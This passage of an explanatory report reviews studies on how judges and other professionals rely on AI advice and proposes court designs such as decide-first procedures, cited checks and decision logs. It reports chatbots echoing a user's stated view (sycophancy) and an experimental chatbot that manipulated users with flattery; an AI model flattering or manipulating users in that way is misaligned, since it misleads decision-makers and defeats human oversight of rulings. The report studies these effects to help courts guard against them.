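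The final revision was less successful. Weak drafts tended to improve, but strong ones often got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes left accepted changes that made careful wording less precise. In a court order, changing "may" to "must" could remove a choice the judge meant to leave open. But everyone used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group. Some of the best drafts probably scored well partly by luck, so their scores would have tended to fall even without AI.

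The type of tool also matters when judges use AI for research. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Powered Lawyering* that Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real sources, improved law students' work without increasing the amount of invented content.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted this idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested which ingredient to replace and with what.

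Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others had one of three forced pauses: deciding first with the option to revise, waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicking a button to see it. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced pause |
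|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The pauses reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people who had to pause still did much worse than people who had no AI. The pauses also hardly changed overall accuracy, apparently because accuracy fell when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% by a rough calculation from the averages. People who think harder about advice seem to reject some good advice as well as bad.

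The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a 30-second wait. Participants who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Judges might put up with more inconvenience than the online participants did. An expert quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) expects professionals in law and medicine to be more willing to accept it.

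Later results are mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and co-authors gave people only part of an explanation and left them to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance in two experiments, one on finding the shortest route through a network (264 people) and one on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). But Vejandla and co-authors found in 2026 that forced pauses did not protect people from biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models, some research suggests that forced pauses can worsen automation bias.

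The closest test among professionals found no advantage in deciding before consulting the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a GPT-4 system either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Deciding first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), though this difference could also be due to chance.

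The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good strategy. The main reason to decide first is to protect against wrong advice, but the trial doesn't show how well it does that. The closest legal evidence is still Agudo and colleagues' experiment on guilt ratings, in which judging first helped people resist wrong advice but also made them reject more right advice.

### Keeping the first view from the AI

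Everett and colleagues' trial also revealed a problem that a court might face in running a decide-first procedure. The physicians pasted their diagnoses into the chatbot along with the case. Although the chatbot was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, its analysis tended to repeat what the physician had written.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. In simulations using the trial's data, the AI's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 8% of cases when the AI hadn't seen the physician's list, and in 79% when it had. The researchers also ran 61 published medical cases through 21 versions of eight models. When the supposed physician had missed the right diagnosis, the models were on average 5 percentage points less likely to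 list it. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while the strongest setting of Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected.

A judge who writes down her view and pastes it into the chatbot may get her own opinion back in what looks like a second opinion. A court can prevent this by storing her first view where the chatbot can't read it. A newer model would probably be less likely to repeat her view, but the court wouldn't have to rely on that.

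### Warnings and flags

A court could also change the form of the advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 lay people read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the caller's race and religion and gave some participants advice from a biased AI. Both groups followed its biased recommendations. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence and left the response to the participants, their decisions did not become biased.

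This is some of the best evidence that a tool can inform a professional without deciding for her. It also fits the finding from Kentucky, where a recommendation changed bail decisions beyond the effect of the risk label. A bail tool could report a missed court date without adding a risk label or recommendation.

Some evidence also supports warnings about the chatbot itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example with flattery. Without protection, they followed its manipulative advice 71.7% of the time. A brief warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit. Each group had only 30 people, so a small benefit is still possible, but the result is a reason not to assume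 that more effort always means more protection.

### AI as critic

If a judge uses a chatbot only to look for weaknesses in her reasoning, she still writes the first draft of the decision herself. No published study appears to have tested this design with judges or measured its effect on rulings.

Everett and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing whether an AI's criticism improves a person's decision. The AI compared its own diagnosis with the physician's, pointed out where they disagreed and commented on both. Among physicians who decided first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after this exchange, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Because the physicians also saw the AI's diagnosis, the gains may have come from seeing a better answer rather than from the criticism.

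Some evidence favors questions over statements. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2023 study by Danry and co-authors, which found that people spotted faulty logic better when AI explanations were phrased as questions than when they stated the reason. A critic could do the same by asking, "What in the file shows that he missed the hearing on purpose?"

A chatbot's criticism can also lead a judge to abandon a correct ruling. If she asks for weaknesses, the chatbot will list some even when her reasoning is sound. Suppose 90 of her 100 rulings are right, and criticism leads her to correct 4 of the 10 wrong ones but abandon 5 of the 90 right ones. She would end up with 89 right rulings. Criticism helps only if she can tell strong objections from weak ones. A trial would have to count both the wrong rulings that judges correct and the right ones they abandon. The trial should compare a chatbot that only criticizes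 with one that also gives its own answer.

### What a log could measure

A court can measure a chatbot's influence much better if it records the judge's first view, her question, the chatbot's answer and her final decision in each case. The court could then calculate how often she adopts advice that conflicts with her first view, and compare that rate across judges, types of case and groups of defendants.

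A court can use the stored questions to check for sycophancy. Suppose a log covers 200 bail cases. The judge told the chatbot which way she was leaning in 120 of them, and it agreed with her in 108 (90%). In the other 80, its answer matched her recorded first view in 42 (53%). The chatbot might have been flattering her, or she might have mentioned her view mainly in easy cases. If the court still had access to the same model, it could find out by rerunning the questions with her view removed, which it couldn't do for a conversation with a law clerk.

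Courts could also look more closely at decisions that follow the AI's advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists measures such as requiring reasons for agreeing with AI as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Most systems require an explanation only when someone overrides the advice, as Kentucky's did, which makes agreeing easier.

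A log can't show whether a judge's final decision was right or how carefully she thought about it. Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple way to measure how much mental effort people put into decisions they make with a machine. A busy judge may also type "release" as her first view without opening the file, or wait to enter one until she has used a private chatbot. Writing down a first view may itself change the decision, so a court would need a randomized trial to measure the effect of the whole procedure.

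Disclosing the chatbot's answer to the lawyers before the ruling lets them correct it, as they could with the printout in Dane County. A note after the ruling that the judge used AI comes too late for that, and it doesn't show whether the AI affected the decision.

### One bail case, two designs

Suppose the 24-year-old warehouse worker charged with burglary missed his court date two years ago because he was in another county's jail. Page 12 of his file records the absence, and page 31 shows that he was in custody that day. The chatbot's search finds page 12 but not page 31.

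In the first design, the chatbot writes a full detention order for the judge to sign. In it, the chatbot writes that the defendant failed to appear and cites page 12. The judge spends two minutes reading the order and opens the citation, which confirms that he was absent. The order leaves out his jail stay, which she will discover only if she reads the rest of the file or the defence lawyer mentions it. If neither happens, she signs a mistaken order even though its citations are all accurate.

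In the second design, she reads the file for three minutes and records a first view hidden from the chatbot. This gives her one chance to find page 31 herself. Suppose she misses it and writes, "Detain, because he has missed court before." The tool then answers a fixed list of questions, each with a quotation from the file. The list includes whether the defendant missed a hearing and whether he was in custody at the time. The search misses page 31 again, but now the tool has to mark the custody question as unanswered. She asks the defence lawyer, who tells her about the jail stay, and she releases the defendant. The log records the change and the reason for it.

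The tool makes the same mistake in both designs. The full draft gives no sign of the missing page, while the cited check leaves a blank that the judge has to fill. That blank appears only if someone put custody on the list. A court has good reason to include it, because the PSA's scoring rules exclude absences during custody. But if the man missed court because he was in hospital, and the list had no question about illness, the cited check could fail too.

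The second design also takes longer. If the cited check and final decision add two minutes, it takes five minutes per case, compared with two for the first design. For 30 defendants, that is two and a half hours instead of one. The court could save time by using the second design only when the draft recommends detention, but it would then be less likely to catch a draft that wrongly recommends release.

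### The evidence for each design

| Design | Best evidence | Who took part | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow check with citations | More accurate and 26% faster (Worledge and colleagues) | 66 law students | Long-term use by court staff |
| Highlighting | 30% faster with no measured loss of quality (Nielsen and colleagues) | 206 law students | Effect of what the program leaves unmarked |
| AI for early research | Better work later without AI (Minnesota Law) | About 100 law students | Better understanding or just better notes |
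| AI for final revision | Weak drafts improved, strong ones often got worse (Minnesota Law) | The same students | No comparison group without AI |
| Decide first or forced pause | Less overreliance on simple tasks (Buçinca and colleagues), but no gain in accuracy over AI first (Everett and colleagues) | 199 online participants; 70 physicians | Effect on judges when the advice is wrong |
| Flag without a recommendation | Biased flags did not bias decisions (the crisis hotline experiment) | 438 clinicians and 516 lay people | Any test in court |
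| AI as critic | Indirect, from AI comments on a first diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 43 of the 70 physicians | Criticism without the AI's own answer |
| Log of first view, question, answer and decision | No test of its effect on decisions | None | Whether judges record an honest first view |
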